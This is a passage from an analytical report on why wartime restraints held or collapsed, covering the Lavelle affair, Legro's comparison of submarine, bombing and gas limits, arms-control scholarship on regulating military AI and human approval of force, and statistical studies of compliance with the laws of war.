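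In late 1971 North Vietnam linked its radars, so that missile crews could use tracking data from other radars and switch on their own only at the last moment. General John Lavelle, who commanded the Seventh Air Force, concluded that the whole system was activated whenever his aircraft crossed the border. Under that interpretation, he could plan attacks in advance without waiting for the enemy to act. *Examining the Lavelle Affair 54 Years Later* (Clodfelter, 2026) reports that an air force inspector later counted 28 unauthorised missions, with 147 sorties.

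On 23 January 1972, after a raid on an airfield at Dong Hoi, a crew radioed that the enemy had not reacted. Lavelle said they could not report "no reaction". By his own account, he meant that radar counted as a reaction. His subordinates understood that they had to report enemy fire. Their form had categories for missiles, anti-aircraft guns, small arms and enemy fighters, but none for radar, so they entered gunfire. They did the same after later raids, but separately sent accurate accounts to Lavelle's headquarters.

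Lonnie Franks, a young intelligence sergeant, ended the arrangement by writing to his senator that he and his colleagues "have been falsifying classified reports", according to WGBH's *Family Fights for Honor of Rogue Vietnam General* (2012). The air force removed Lavelle, and a Senate committee voted to keep him on the retired list as a major general, two ranks lower.

Clodfelter argues that Lavelle neither broke the rules nor falsified reports. He has good evidence that Lavelle's superiors wanted the rules interpreted loosely. After one of the first raids, the air force chief of staff complained to Lavelle only about the poor bombing. On 3 February 1972 President Richard Nixon, who was about to visit China and wanted no publicity, told the American ambassador to South Vietnam that the military could hit missile sites: "Do it, but don't say it." Nixon later called Lavelle's dismissal a "bad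 rap" in private but defended it in public. *Lavelle and the Nixon Tapes* reports that President Obama asked the Senate in 2010 to restore Lavelle's rank. The Senate committee refused, but Congress restored one of the two ranks he had lost in its defence act for 2025.

The tapes don't fully clear Lavelle, though. Nixon gave his permission almost three months after the first raids, and Clodfelter does not show that anyone passed it on to Lavelle. Thompson also reports that the targets were increasingly trucks and missile transporters, while Nixon had named missile sites. Lavelle reasoned that the trucks supplied the air defences. He did not attack the tanks gathering to invade the South, because he could find no way to justify it under the rule.

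Washington's control depended on reports written by the people it was trying to control. Their superiors encouraged them to stretch the rule, and the president preferred to make a secret exception rather than change the rule openly.

### The wider air war of 1972

On 30 March 1972 North Vietnam invaded the South with more than 100,000 soldiers and hundreds of tanks. Within weeks Nixon sent B-52 heavy bombers against oil tanks at Haiphong. On 9 May the US navy mined the harbour, which Johnson had always refused to do. Fighter attacks on the North tripled to about 6,000 a month. In December B-52s bombed targets close to Hanoi.

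Nixon had visited Beijing in February and was due in Moscow in May. He thought the Soviet Union might cancel the summit but would do little militarily beyond trying to resupply North Vietnam. The summit went ahead. Nixon also had stronger military reasons for bombing than Johnson, because an army with tanks and artillery used far more fuel and ammunition than guerrillas did. New laser-guided bombs let a single fighter destroy part of a bridge, which had previously taken repeated raids. Even so, Nixon did not invade the North or use nuclear weapons, and Thompson judges that Hanoi and Haiphong were largely spared.

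### Why some of the limits held

Fear of a larger war best explains why Truman spared Manchuria but not North Korean cities, and why Nixon dropped several of Johnson's limits once he expected China and the Soviet Union to stay out. The events of 1972 don't isolate this cause, because the invasion and the new bombs also made heavier bombing more attractive. But Johnson had wanted to control the bombing so that he could ease off if China threatened to retaliate.

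Clear geographic lines helped, but less than they might seem to. Schelling argued that rivals who cannot negotiate tend to settle on conspicuous limits of this kind, and the Yalu was an obvious one. The circles around Hanoi and Haiphong were also precise, but Nixon overrode them. During 1965, Johnson repeatedly extended northward the area in which pilots could look for their own targets. A clear line makes a breach easy to recognise, but a government still needs a reason not to cross it. At the Yalu, the reason was China's army and the Soviet Union behind it.

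The limited stakes for the United States mattered at least as much. It settled for a draw in Korea, and the fall of South Vietnam in 1975 did not put the United States itself in danger. For Truman and Johnson, keeping the limits and risking failure in a distant country was usually safer than escalating and risking war with China or the Soviet Union.

A government fighting for survival may think escalation is less dangerous than restraint. In January 1917 Germany's leaders accepted a probable war with the United States because they expected ruin if the existing war dragged on. Nuclear weapons could still deter a desperate government if using them would bring destruction sooner than defeat would. Korea and Vietnam offer little evidence of this. The North Korean and North Vietnamese governments had much more at stake than the United States, but they had no nuclear weapons and could not bomb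 American cities, so nobody can tell whether they would have held back. China also had more at stake in Korea than the United States did, and it did not bomb Pusan or Japan, but its air force was too weak for this to prove much.

The same problem applies to the White House's control of targets. Johnson could weigh a strike on oil depots against his travel plans because a few days' delay put no American city at risk. A government whose own cities were under attack would have much less patience with waiting for that kind of approval.

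## Comparisons across cases: what set the surviving restraint apart

There are several possible reasons why the limits on submarines, bombing, gas and the Korean border each held or collapsed, and no single case can show which reason mattered most. Comparison helps when cases are alike in most respects but turned out differently. The three interwar limits come close to this. Governments negotiated them in the same years, and many of the same leaders then had to decide whether to keep them in the same war. The political scientist Jeffrey Legro used this similarity in his 1996 article *Culture and Preferences in the International Cooperation Two-Step*.

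### Legro's eight cases

Each of Legro's eight cases is one country's policy on one kind of warfare, such as American policy on submarines. The "two-step" in his title refers to what a government wants and how it then responds to its enemy. Theories of cooperation had mostly focused on the second step. Legro asked whether each government wanted to keep the limit in the first place, and he tested two predictions.

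One prediction, based on the balance of advantage, was that a state would want to drop a limit if it would gain more than its enemy from unrestricted fighting, and to keep the limit if it would lose more. The other was based on organisational culture, meaning an armed service's settled beliefs about how wars should be fought. It was that a state would drop a limit that hindered its service's favourite method, and keep a limit on a method the service disliked.

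These predictions often conflict. In 1939 Britain had a weaker air force than Germany and feared for London, so the balance of advantage predicted restraint. But RAF leaders had spent two decades preparing to bomb an enemy's homeland, so culture predicted the opposite. The Luftwaffe was stronger, yet it had trained mainly to support the army. At sea, German submariners had built their service around attacking trade, while British admirals saw submarines mainly as support for the battle fleet. Neither country's army liked gas much.

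Legro worked out each service's culture from its plans and internal papers, to avoid inferring it from the wartime behavior he was trying to explain. Culture predicted seven of the eight outcomes correctly, and the balance of advantage predicted three. Tossing a coin for each case would get seven or more right about once in 28 attempts, so luck is an unlikely explanation, though the cases aren't fully independent because the same few governments appear in several of them.

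Culture could have such a large effect because a service prepares for the war it expects to fight. When the British Cabinet wanted to hit back in May 1940, it had a bomber force with plans for attacking the Ruhr. In 1944 Churchill wanted to use gas, but his advisers told him this would divert aircraft from better uses. Ministers made the final choice both times, but their options depended on what their officers had developed or neglected years earlier.

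### Reciprocity in Legro's sample

Legro's most important finding about rival pressure is that reciprocity was largely constant across the three kinds of warfare. Britain and Germany could each answer a torpedoed freighter, a bombed city or a gas attack in kind. Reciprocity alone therefore cannot explain why restraint held for gas but collapsed for submarine attacks on merchant ships and the bombing of cities.

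Reciprocity may still have been necessary. Legro left out cases where Japan could not retaliate, such as the American fire raids on Japanese cities. This was reasonable in a study of cooperation, since a country that cannot hit back has little to offer in return for restraint. But it removed the cases that could best have shown what happens without reciprocity. Japan's use of gas, widely against China but hardly at all against the United States, fills some of that gap. Together with Legro's results, it suggests that the ability to retaliate was often needed for restraint but was not enough on its own.

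Reciprocity was also probably less constant than Legro's argument requires. Britain depended on seaborne imports, while the British blockade had already driven most German merchant ships off the oceans. British submarines had few German freighters to sink, so Germany risked much less than Britain by abandoning the submarine rule. A defender of reciprocity could argue that the rule collapsed because retaliation at sea was so unequal. Bombing is harder for that defender to explain, because both countries had large cities to lose.

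### Doubts about coding culture

Michael Desch, another political scientist, objected in a 1998 article, *Culture Clash*, that cultural variables are hard to define and measure. People in an armed service hold different beliefs, and a researcher who already knows how the war went may settle on the ones that fit the outcome.

The one case that culture failed to predict shows the difficulty of deciding whose beliefs count as a navy's culture. The US Navy had organised itself around battleships, much like the Royal Navy, so its culture should have favoured keeping the submarine rule, but it dropped the rule within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor. Holwitt's later research found that some American officers had planned an unrestricted campaign before the war, while submarine captains were training for an orthodox one. Culture predicts the US Navy's decision if the planners' beliefs count, but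 not if the captains' do.

Beliefs were not always settled, either. The British air commanders Portal and Peirse each moved towards the other's view of bombing after they changed jobs in 1940. Legro could reply that they disagreed within narrow bounds, since neither proposed giving up long-range bombing. That seems right, but then culture is a better guide to whether a service will push against a limit than to how far it will go.

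Legro's account also depends on when the restraint on bombing ended. He dates its collapse to the British decision of May 1940 to attack targets in Germany. Lamberth and Scharre, in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, date it to August, when German crews bombed London by mistake, and conclude that limits are harder to keep when forces can easily break them by accident. The earlier date fits the record better, because by August British bombers had been attacking the Ruhr for three months and Jodl had already proposed terror raids disguised as reprisals. The accident probably affected when each side began bombing the other's capital, but it does not explain why both air forces were ready to do so.

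If Legro is right, a force-approval rule is at risk when officers see it as an obstacle to the way they want to fight. An army that has bought autonomous weapons for their speed would probably look for exceptions early. Officers who regard shared control as part of sound command might defend the same rule even under considerable pressure. Legro's eight cases cannot show this directly, because they all concern limits on what a state did to its enemies.

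### Strong norms and the gas taboo

In his 1997 article *Which Norms Matter?*, Legro set out three tests of the strength of international norms, the shared standards that governments recognise for their conduct. Specificity is how clearly people understand what a norm permits and forbids. Durability is how long the norm has existed and how well it has survived violations. Concordance is how widely governments accept it in their diplomacy and treaties.

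By these tests the submarine rule was the strongest and the limit on bombing the weakest, with gas in between. Yet Germany began loosening the submarine rule in the first month of the war, while the bombing restraint lasted until the following spring and the gas restraint mostly held. If strong norms produced restraint, submarine warfare should have stayed limited the longest. Legro concluded that organisational culture explained the pattern better than the strength of the norms did. His result suggests that careful drafting and signatures cannot be the main protection for a limit.

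But a norm can have force that treaties and diplomatic statements don't capture, as Richard Price argued about gas in his 1997 book *The Chemical Weapons Taboo*. He doubted that gas was naturally more repellent than other weapons, since people have called many new weapons barbaric and then got used to them. He traced the taboo to a series of political accidents. The Hague Declaration of 1899 banned gas shells before any army depended on them, which marked gas off as a separate kind of weapon. After the First World War, supporters of the chemical industry and the gas services exaggerated what gas could do to cities because they wanted money and protection, and this helped make the public more afraid of it.

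Scharre and Lamberth put more weight on an ancient aversion to poison, which they find in Indian texts well over two thousand years old. Their ratings of past agreements suggest only a loose link between that aversion and restraint in using gas. They rate the Hague ban on poison of 1899 and 1907 a success and the 1899 ban on gas shells a failure, although the First World War tested both. These ratings are consistent only if chlorine and phosgene don't count as poison. Price's account explains this better because he expects the boundaries of a taboo to depend on how people happened to classify a weapon.

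Price also connected the taboo to ideas about how "civilised" nations should fight one another. This could help explain why Italy used gas in Ethiopia and Japan used it in China, but fear of retaliation would also explain why those countries were the victims. The American debate of 1945 is better evidence for Price's argument, because fear of Japanese retaliation explains little of it.

### Checklists from arms control

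Legal scholars and defence analysts have compared many more weapons than Legro did, though in much less depth. Sean Watts lists six properties that affect whether states can regulate a weapon, as Scharre and Lamberth report:

- **Effectiveness:** states resist limits on a weapon that gives them new access to enemy targets or lets them dominate.
- **Novelty:** the record is mixed, since states tried to restrict early bombing from the air but resisted limits on some other new weapons.
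- **Deployment:** a weapon that armed forces already rely on is harder to restrict.
- **Medical compatibility:** states are less likely to ban a weapon whose wounds army hospitals know how to treat.
- **Disruptiveness:** powerful states often try to restrain weapons that threaten their position, but they seldom succeed.
- **Notoriety:** public disapproval can make a limit more likely.

Rebecca Crootof examines complete bans and lists eight factors that affect their success. States are more likely to ban a weapon that causes needless suffering or that nobody can aim at soldiers alone. They resist a ban if the weapon has proved useful, and more strongly if nothing else can do the same job. A narrow, clear ban has better prospects, as does one that builds on an earlier treaty, unless new technology has made the weapon more useful. Public campaigns sometimes help. Success also depends on how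 many states join and which ones, because a ban has little effect if the weapon's main users stay out.

Watts and Crootof agree that effectiveness is probably the most important factor. Scharre and Lamberth also put military value first, but they weigh it against how horrible a weapon seems. Nuclear weapons are far more horrible than gas, yet the states that have them keep them because they are uniquely powerful. Gas has some military value, since even the threat of it forces an enemy to fight in masks that restrict breathing and vision, but that value was limited. Scharre and Lamberth report that British planners in the Second World War expected explosive bombs to work better than gas against troops landing on the beaches. The planners intended to use gas on ports the Germans had captured, where dockworkers would have no protection.

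In their scheme, states must both want a limit and be able to make it work. Whether they can make it work depends on four things: whether everyone understands the limit, whether armed forces can obey it in practice, whether each side can tell if the other is obeying, and how many states have to take part. In their view, the submarine and bombing rules failed largely because the rules allowed a weapon in some circumstances and forbade it in others, and because crews found these distinctions hard to follow in war.

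Their list of past agreements gives this idea some support. Three entries regulate how states may use a weapon without banning it. Scharre and Lamberth rate two of these, the submarine rules and the 1980 rules on land mines, as failures, and the third, the 1980 rules on incendiary weapons, as a mixed success. Of the sixteen entries they class as bans on use, they rate seven as successful or largely successful, two as qualified successes, three as failures and one as short-lived. It is unknown whether the remaining three, all ancient, succeeded.

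These figures depend on how the rules are classified, though. The list counts the 1907 rule against bombing undefended towns as a ban on use, even though it restricted only the targets. More seriously, states may agree to ban a weapon completely because they don't much need it. The clear rule and the later restraint would then both result from the weapon's low value. When Britain proposed a very clear rule in 1921, the abolition of submarines, the other naval powers refused because they wanted to keep theirs. Scharre and Lamberth suggest that total bans on submarines and aircraft might have fared better than limits on their use. That may be true, but states would first have had to agree to those bans.

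The 2008 treaty on cluster munitions, weapons that scatter many small bombs, shows how states can make a rule look simpler than it is. Its prohibition applies "under any circumstances", but its definition of a cluster munition leaves out several weapons that also release smaller explosives. Australia made sure it could keep its anti-tank shells. Scharre and Lamberth think this construction strengthens the stigma while allowing the exceptions that governments demanded. A rule for approving force could likewise plainly require several approvers and carefully define the orders it covers. A leader who wanted to weaken the rule would then probably do so through the definition.

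### Four restraints side by side

Scharre and Lamberth do not score the Korean limits, which protected a place and had no treaty behind them. Adding the Yalu border to the interwar cases helps because it limited the use of ordinary weapons. The scores below are judgements based on the case histories, and several are debatable.

| Factor | Submarines against merchant ships | Bombing of cities | Gas on the battlefield | Attacks across the Yalu |
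|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected military gain from dropping the limit | High | High, especially for Britain after France fell | Low to moderate, and disputed | Moderate to high |
| Horror at the forbidden act | Moderate, highest when liners sank | High before the war, lower during it | High | Low |
| Clarity of the limit | Mixed: clear duties, but no definition of a merchant ship | Low | High, apart from tear gas and phosphorus | High |
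| Ability to comply and still fight effectively | Low | Low for night bombers | High | Moderate to high |
| Ease of detecting a breach | Mixed: sinkings were obvious, their circumstances less so | Low: damage was obvious, the intended target was not | High for large attacks | High for bombing, low for disguised pilots |
| Main states whose restraint was needed | Several naval powers | Two at first, in western Europe | Several | Three |
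| Enemy's ability to retaliate | Present but unequal | Present in Europe, absent for Japan against American cities | Present among major powers, absent for Ethiopia and China | Present |
| Result | Collapsed | Collapsed | Mostly held | Mostly held |

The two limits that held were clearer and easier to obey than the two that collapsed, and large breaches of them were easier to detect. This fits Scharre and Lamberth's scheme well. But because these three factors vary together in all four cases, the cases can't show which of them mattered, or whether all did. If each of the seven factors could only be high or low, there would be 128 combinations, and four cases can cover at most four of them.

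Hindsight also affects the scores. The gas limit looks clear now partly because it held. If the Allies' use of phosphorus in Normandy had led Germany to retaliate with gas, historians would probably call the line between smoke, incendiaries and gas too vague to hold.

A comparison of so few cases is better at ruling out simple explanations than at establishing causes. Horror was not necessary for restraint, because the United States burned North Korean towns but did not bomb Manchurian airfields, though few people thought bombing an airfield was more horrible. Horror was not sufficient either, since people in the 1930s dreaded the bombing of cities at least as much as gas, and cities were bombed anyway. The restraint on bombing between Britain and Germany collapsed even though it had few participants. Clear boundaries also failed to preserve the zones around Hanoi and Haiphong where bombing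 was restricted.

Military value is harder to dismiss as an explanation. MacArthur thought bombing China would bring a large advantage, but Truman's government kept the limit because it feared a wider war more than it wanted that advantage. The explanation therefore has to weigh the expected gain against the harm from the enemy's likely response. Defined this broadly, military value can explain almost any decision after the event. Testing it requires evidence of what leaders expected beforehand, which the German records of January 1917 and the American gas plans of 1945 partly provide.

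### Lessons drawn for military AI

Lamberth and Scharre use these comparisons to argue that states cannot ban military AI as a whole but might limit particular uses. "No AI" is less clear than "no gas", because people disagree about what AI is and armed forces use it for everything from maintenance schedules to targeting. They compare a general ban to a promise by nineteenth-century states not to industrialise their armies. They find the ban on blinding lasers more encouraging. It forbids lasers designed to blind people permanently, whatever their power or wavelength, so changes in the technology have not made it obsolete. It also allows lasers that dazzle an enemy temporarily.

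Detecting a breach would be much harder than it was with gas. An autonomous weapon can look exactly like one that needs a human operator, and its owner can change the software after inspectors leave. Lamberth and Scharre consider four ways round this:

- Inspectors could examine the software and monitor it continuously. But an innocent update on the eve of a war might look like cheating and alarm the other side.
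- States could limit features that are visible from outside. If they feared swarms of small autonomous drones, for instance, they could ban all small armed drones.
- They could agree on how machines must behave, such as how close an unmanned warship may come to another ship. A software update could change the behaviour overnight, however.
- They could control the advanced chips needed to train the most capable models.

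The last option depends on how quickly the technology spreads. Lamberth and Scharre noted that freely available equivalents of the text model GPT-3 and the image generator DALL·E appeared 14 and 15 months after the originals. Running a trained model also takes far less computing power than training it, so controls on chips are much less effective once a model is public.

None of these methods would work well for a force-approval rule. Lamberth and Scharre concede that an adversary probably could not observe limits on AI in the command of nuclear weapons, and the number of people who must approve an order is just as hard to observe. A rival might see that a drone did not fire, but not whether three officers had refused permission or the drone had failed to find a target.

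Timing may matter more than the comparison of weapons suggests. Scharre and Lamberth think states can more easily give up a weapon that their forces don't yet depend on, which fits Legro's emphasis on the habits of armed services. But a weapon's newness can also make restraint harder. Scharre and Lamberth argue that in 1915 nobody knew how little gas would achieve, and that Germany was desperate to break the stalemate. Germany also feared that France would use gas first, and mistaken American newspaper reports of a French gas shell may have added to that fear. Exaggerated claims about a rival's autonomous weapons could similarly affect a government deciding whether to keep requiring human approval for force.

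*Navigating the Minefield* (Bell, 2025), a paper by an American army colonel, argues that the interwar submarine treaties failed because they lacked clear operational definitions, transparency and a way to hold violators to account. It also warns that any country with autonomous weapons will face immense pressure to use them with fewer restrictions against an equal opponent. That warning is well founded, but vagueness explains only part of the collapse. The treaties left "merchant ship" undefined, which helped Germany justify its attacks on armed British vessels. However, the American order of December 1941 did not stem from any misunderstanding of the rule. Legro also rated the submarine rule the strongest of the three norms.

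Bell treats unrestricted submarine warfare as an early example of a weapon without meaningful human control. Such control, in his sense, requires that people understand what a weapon is doing, can intervene, and answer for the result. The comparison works for identifying targets, since a captain at a periscope often could not tell a liner from a troopship. It works badly for control, because a human captain ordered each attack, usually with permission from superiors. The restraint collapsed after 1939 because those superiors changed their orders, so keeping a person in charge of each shot would not have saved it.

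Bell's other two comparisons are closer to autonomous weapons. A land mine keeps killing after the people who laid it have left, so he wants limits on where and how long an autonomous weapon can operate. In "signature strikes", American drones attacked people who behaved like militants, even when nobody knew who they were. Bell concludes that commanders must be able to find out why a machine chose a target.

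Bell proposes stricter controls as weapons become more independent. He prefers weapons that require a person to authorise each attack, followed by weapons that choose targets within limits set by people who continue to supervise them. He would allow fully autonomous attacks only in narrowly defined conditions. Bell accepts that these controls might put the United States at a disadvantage but thinks going without them would be riskier. As an exception, weapons that have lost contact with their operators could respond on their own under strict conditions programmed beforehand. But that exception might cover much of the fighting against an enemy that jams communications.

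## Statistical studies of compliance with the laws of war

Most of the restraints compared so far are famous because something dramatic happened to them. Large samples also include obscure wars in which armies kept a rule and drew little attention for it. With hundreds of cases, a researcher can estimate the effect of one factor while holding others roughly constant, which isn't possible with four. But these studies lose detail because they reduce each war to a few numbers.

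### How Morrow and Jo scored the wars

The political scientists James Morrow and Hyeran Jo built a data set covering wars between states from the Boxer Rebellion of 1900 to the Gulf War of 1991. *Compliance with the Laws of War* (Morrow and Jo 2006) introduced it, and a draft of Morrow's later book, in IILJ's *Hauser Globalization Colloquium Fall 2009* (2009), explains it at length. Morrow and Jo split each war into pairs of enemies, leaving out countries that never fought each other and merging forces under a single command. They then scored how each country treated the other on nine issues: bombing, ceasefires, chemical and biological weapons, civilians, cultural property, conduct at sea, prisoners, the wounded, and declarations of war. For example, French treatment of German prisoners in the First World War and German treatment of French prisoners are separate cases.

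Coders scored each case from 1 to 4 for how bad the violations were and from 1 to 4 for how frequent they were. Multiplying the two scores gives a scale from 1 to 16, which Morrow grouped into four levels. Full compliance meant no reported violations. High compliance meant minor violations, or major ones that were infrequent. At the third level, low compliance, major violations were common. At the fourth, they were so frequent that the rule hardly existed in practice. The coders also recorded whether a government had ordered the violations, how clearly illegal they were, and how good the evidence was.

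The study judged every war by the latest standards, including drafts that never became law. For bombing, it used a 1938 draft convention that no state signed. Of the 947 cases scored from evidence, 41 per cent showed full compliance, 32 per cent high compliance and 21 per cent low compliance. The remaining 6 per cent fell in the lowest category.

### Enemies tended to behave alike

Excluding declarations of war, the two enemies had the same level of compliance on a given issue 54 per cent of the time and were within one level of each other 93 per cent of the time.

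Compliance was full or high in 77 per cent of cases where both enemies had ratified the latest treaty on the issue, and in 70 per cent of the others. This small gap reflects both the effect of treaties and differences between issues. For example, every bombing case falls in the second group because no treaty on bombing existed. Morrow therefore used regressions, which estimate the effect of each factor while allowing for the others.

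Morrow (2016), a technical supplement, reports that joint ratification strengthened reciprocity, roughly doubling a state's response to its enemy's conduct. Across all cases, each extra point of enemy violations on the sixteen-point scale was associated with about a third of a point more by the state itself, compared with about two-thirds of a point where both states had ratified. These figures come from separate models, so the doubling is only approximate. Other estimates of the increase in the IILJ draft range from about 25 per cent to 162 per cent, depending on the comparison.

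Stronger reciprocity can lead states to match an enemy's violations as well as its compliance, but on balance Morrow found better compliance when both sides had ratified. The enemy's conduct also mattered a good deal. When both had ratified, a state's own compliance fell by roughly one level if its enemy went from full compliance to none.

First violations usually came early in a war, if they came at all. The daily risk of a first violation fell by more than a third in the first ten days and to about an eighth of its initial level within a year. After one side's first violation, the other had about a five-in-six chance of committing its own within five days.

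Retaliation seems to have stayed within each issue. A state that behaved unusually badly on one issue often did so on others, but its enemy's bad conduct on one issue poorly predicted its own conduct on another. That fits the Second World War, when Britain and Germany bombed each other's cities without going on to use gas.

Morrow also examined seventeen cases in which a state committed serious violations early although his model predicted none. In at least eleven, he judged that the violator stood to gain even if its enemy retaliated. Italy could bomb Ethiopians who had too few aircraft to respond in kind, and Germany had more to gain than Britain from unrestricted submarine warfare. He made these judgements knowing how the wars turned out, but they agree with the submarine histories, in which expected gain best explained the largest decisions.

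### Democracies and ratification

In *When Do States Follow the Laws of War?*, Morrow (2007) found that ratifying a treaty the enemy had not ratified predicted better compliance only among democracies. In his main model, democracies that had done so scored about 1.2 units better than democracies that had not ratified, on a scale where neighbouring levels of compliance are about 1.3 to 1.5 units apart. For other governments the difference was practically zero. They complied better only when both sides had ratified, presumably because they then expected retaliation.

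Democracies that had not ratified the relevant treaty behaved worse than other governments that had not. Their large bombing campaigns explain about a third of that gap. The pattern fits better with the idea that voters, courts or officials hold a democratic government to commitments it has formally accepted than with the idea that democracies hold back because their citizens object to cruelty. If so, an approval rule in a democracy would have better prospects if it were written into law than if it rested on custom, though a treaty with other states is only loosely comparable to a domestic rule.

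The evidence that clear rules work better is weaker than the comparison of gas with bombing might suggest. Morrow expected states to respond more strongly to clearly illegal violations. They did so only where at least one side had not ratified the relevant treaty. Where both had ratified, he found only ten cases of violations whose legality was in real dispute, too few to settle the question.

### Why gas has the best record

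Compliance varied as much between issues as with any other factor Morrow measured. It was about one level lower for the treatment of civilians, the worst issue, than for chemical and biological weapons, the best. The table follows his ranking, and its percentages come from his counts of pairs in which at least one side committed a violation.

| Issue, from best to worst compliance | Pairs of enemies | Pairs in which neither side committed a violation | Who is able to break the rule |
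|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | 102 | 77% | Commanders who issue the weapons |
| Ceasefires | 34 | 38% | Local commanders |
| Conduct at sea | 50 | 24% | Ship captains |
| Bombing | 80 | 25% | Pilots |
| Cultural property | 33 | 3% | Any soldier |
| The wounded | 59 | 3% | Any soldier |
| Prisoners | 85 | 7% | Any soldier |
| Civilians | 90 | 2% | Any soldier |

Morrow attributes the ranking to the factor in the last column. A soldier cannot fire gas shells unless a commander supplies them, but anyone with a rifle can shoot a prisoner. Some soldiers will break a rule that individuals can easily break, even against orders. The enemy often cannot tell whether a few undisciplined soldiers broke the rule or whether the violation was deliberate policy. If it retaliates, repeated reprisals between units can destroy a rule that both governments wanted to keep.

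The explanation is plausible, but the coders' assumptions create part of the pattern. When the coders had no information about how an army treated civilians, prisoners or the wounded, they assumed some violations, because they believed even the best armies commit a few. They assumed a clean record on gas when specialist histories did not mention a country using it. Morrow reran his analysis without the assumed scores and found the same ranking. But the IILJ draft generally treats the clean records for gas as evidence rather than as assumed scores, so he probably left them in.

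A good average for compliance can also hide the collapse of a restraint in the most important wars. Conduct at sea and bombing rank third and fourth, although both restraints failed in the Second World War. The average counts a short war between minor navies in the same way as the Battle of the Atlantic. In the nine pairs of opponents where both sides used chemical or biological weapons, their combined compliance was worse than on any other issue where both sides committed violations. Nine pairs is a small sample, and some of them come from the First World War.

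### Two studies of civilian deaths

In *Covenants Without the Sword* (2006), Valentino, Huth and Croco counted the civilians whom states deliberately killed in wars between 1900 and 2003. They found no evidence that states bound by the Hague or Geneva Conventions killed fewer, even when those states were democracies or when both sides had joined. The result held when they excluded the two world wars.

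States killed more civilians in wars of attrition, where each side tries to wear the other down, and in campaigns against guerrillas. They also killed more in long wars and when they had expansive aims. Valentino and colleagues argue that states kill civilians when they expect the killing to force an early surrender or damage the enemy's war production.

This does not flatly contradict Morrow, because he pooled eight issues and they studied one. Treaties might restrain the use of gas without protecting civilians. That possibility is not enough to explain the different results, though, because Morrow found that joint ratification improved compliance most clearly on the issues where individual soldiers can break the rules, and the treatment of civilians is one of these. The measures also differ. A government that killed ten thousand civilians instead of a hundred thousand might still get Morrow's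 worst score, while a count of deaths would show a large improvement.

Pressure from other countries may matter more than signing a treaty. *Compliance with International Humanitarian Law*, a 2014 article by Prorok and Appel, used the same counts of civilian deaths for 80 wars. It argues that states spare civilians when they expect allies, trading partners or other third parties to punish them, and the statistical tests supported this. Germany similarly restricted its submarine attacks after Wilson's threat in April 1916, but its decision in January 1917 to resume unrestricted attacks shows the limits of such pressure.

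Alexander Downes came closest to a statistical test of rival pressure. In *Desperate Times, Desperate Measures* (2006), he analysed wars between states from 1816 to 2003 and found two main reasons for targeting civilians. One was the wish to annex territory, which gives an invader a motive to get rid of the people living there. The other was desperation. As a war of attrition drags on, a government becomes more anxious to win and to save its own soldiers' lives, and attacking civilians offers a way to keep fighting while limiting its losses. He also found support for this account in the British blockade that starved Germany in the First World War.

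Two separately built data sets therefore link attrition to civilian killing, which makes a coincidence unlikely. But in both, the kind of war serves only as a proxy for desperation, and a long war also gives a state more time to kill people for any reason. Desperation is also not quite the same as rival pressure, since the prospect of defeat can tempt a government to break the rules even when its enemy keeps all of them. And desperation was evidently not enough to bring about gas warfare in 1945.

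Much of the apparent conflict between Morrow's finding that violations start early and Downes's argument comes from a difference in what they measured. Morrow dated the first violation even if it was minor, so a state could break a rule in the first week and adopt a policy of mass killing only years later. He also found more violations in wars with heavier casualties and among losers. He found only nine cases of serious violations that began after at least a year of war. Of the violators in these cases, only Serbia, which marched some 40,000 Austro-Hungarian prisoners across the Albanian mountains in 1915, was clearly losing. The case closest to Downes's idea was probably Iraq's use of gas against Iran in 1983, when Iranian forces were gaining ground.

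These studies give little reason to think that democracies show more restraint. Valentino and colleagues found no effect of regime type, and *Restraint or Propellant?*, a later article by Downes, found democracies significantly more likely than other states to kill over 50,000 civilians in a war. According to a summary of Downes in *Targeting Civilians in War*, quick victories over much weaker opponents allowed democracies to win the 1991 and 2003 wars against Iraq without targeting civilians. The same governments might act differently in a long war against an equally strong opponent, which is the kind of war in which an approval rule would have to hold.

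### Selection, shared conditions and missing evidence

States tend to ratify treaties they already mean to obey, so ratification would predict good behaviour even if the treaty changed nothing. Morrow largely accepts this in *Order within Anarchy*, where he argues that ratification "screens out" states that will not respect limits, so that the others know what to expect. In *Gaming the Laws of War*, a review of Morrow's book, the legal scholar Chilton infers that pressing reluctant governments to ratify would make ratification less informative. Ratification of the 1949 Geneva Conventions may already be uninformative, because nearly every state has joined them.

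Germany's treatment of prisoners in the Second World War shows how hard it is to isolate a treaty's effect. According to Morrow's figures, cited by Chilton, about 4 per cent of western prisoners in German camps died, against 57 per cent of Soviet prisoners. The difference fits Morrow's theory, since Germany and the western powers had ratified the relevant treaties and the Soviet Union had not. But Germany was also fighting a war of conquest and racial extermination in the east, and would probably have starved Soviet prisoners even if the Soviet Union had ratified the treaties.

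Reciprocity raises a similar problem. Two enemies may both behave badly because the war is bitter, they are fighting in crowded cities, or both armies are badly disciplined. Morrow's scores cover whole wars, so they cannot show who responded to whom. His dates help with first violations, but two armies that start fighting over the same villages might both begin shooting prisoners in the same week without either taking revenge.

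Morrow tried to correct for this with instrumental variables. He predicted the enemy's conduct from its characteristics, such as how democratic it was, and then tested whether the predicted conduct affected the state's own. All twelve of his estimates still showed reciprocity. But the correction works only if those characteristics don't influence the state's conduct in any other way, which is doubtful. A state might treat a democracy's soldiers better because it fears bad coverage in that democracy's newspapers or hopes for generous peace terms.

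Restraint is also hard to measure. In Articles of War's *Beyond Compliance Symposium* (2024), Christoph Dworschak and Hyunjung Park point out that researchers have to infer compliance from the absence of reported violations, though violations may have gone unreported. A country may also have no record of using gas because it never had any use for it. Counts of civilian deaths can include deaths that the law permits, and they leave out accidental deaths that were illegal because an army took too few precautions. If a study counts only mass killings, a government that switches to many smaller ones will seem to have improved.

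### Why there is no such data set for force-approval rules

These problems would be far worse for force-approval rules. A treaty has a public text and a ratification date, but a rule on who must approve an attack may exist only in a secret order, and a leader can change it without telling anyone. Outsiders can rarely see a breach, so the best evidence is in the military's own records, and the men who filled in those records in Lavelle's command falsified them.

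A researcher would also need to count proposed attacks that were refused, which are recorded only in the military's own files. Even those files would understate how much the rule restrained commanders, because commanders may stop proposing attacks they expect to be refused, as the Joint Chiefs did when President Johnson chose bombing targets at his Tuesday lunches.

Morrow's design compares how two enemies treated each other. It would be hard to apply to approval rules, even with open archives, because the enemy of a government with such a rule may have nothing comparable. Governments also adopt these rules for the weapons and leaders that worry them most, so a simple comparison of states with and without the rules would have the same selection problem as studies of treaties. A study of coups using automated forces would have no past cases to count.

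## How restraints were restored after wars, and eroded again

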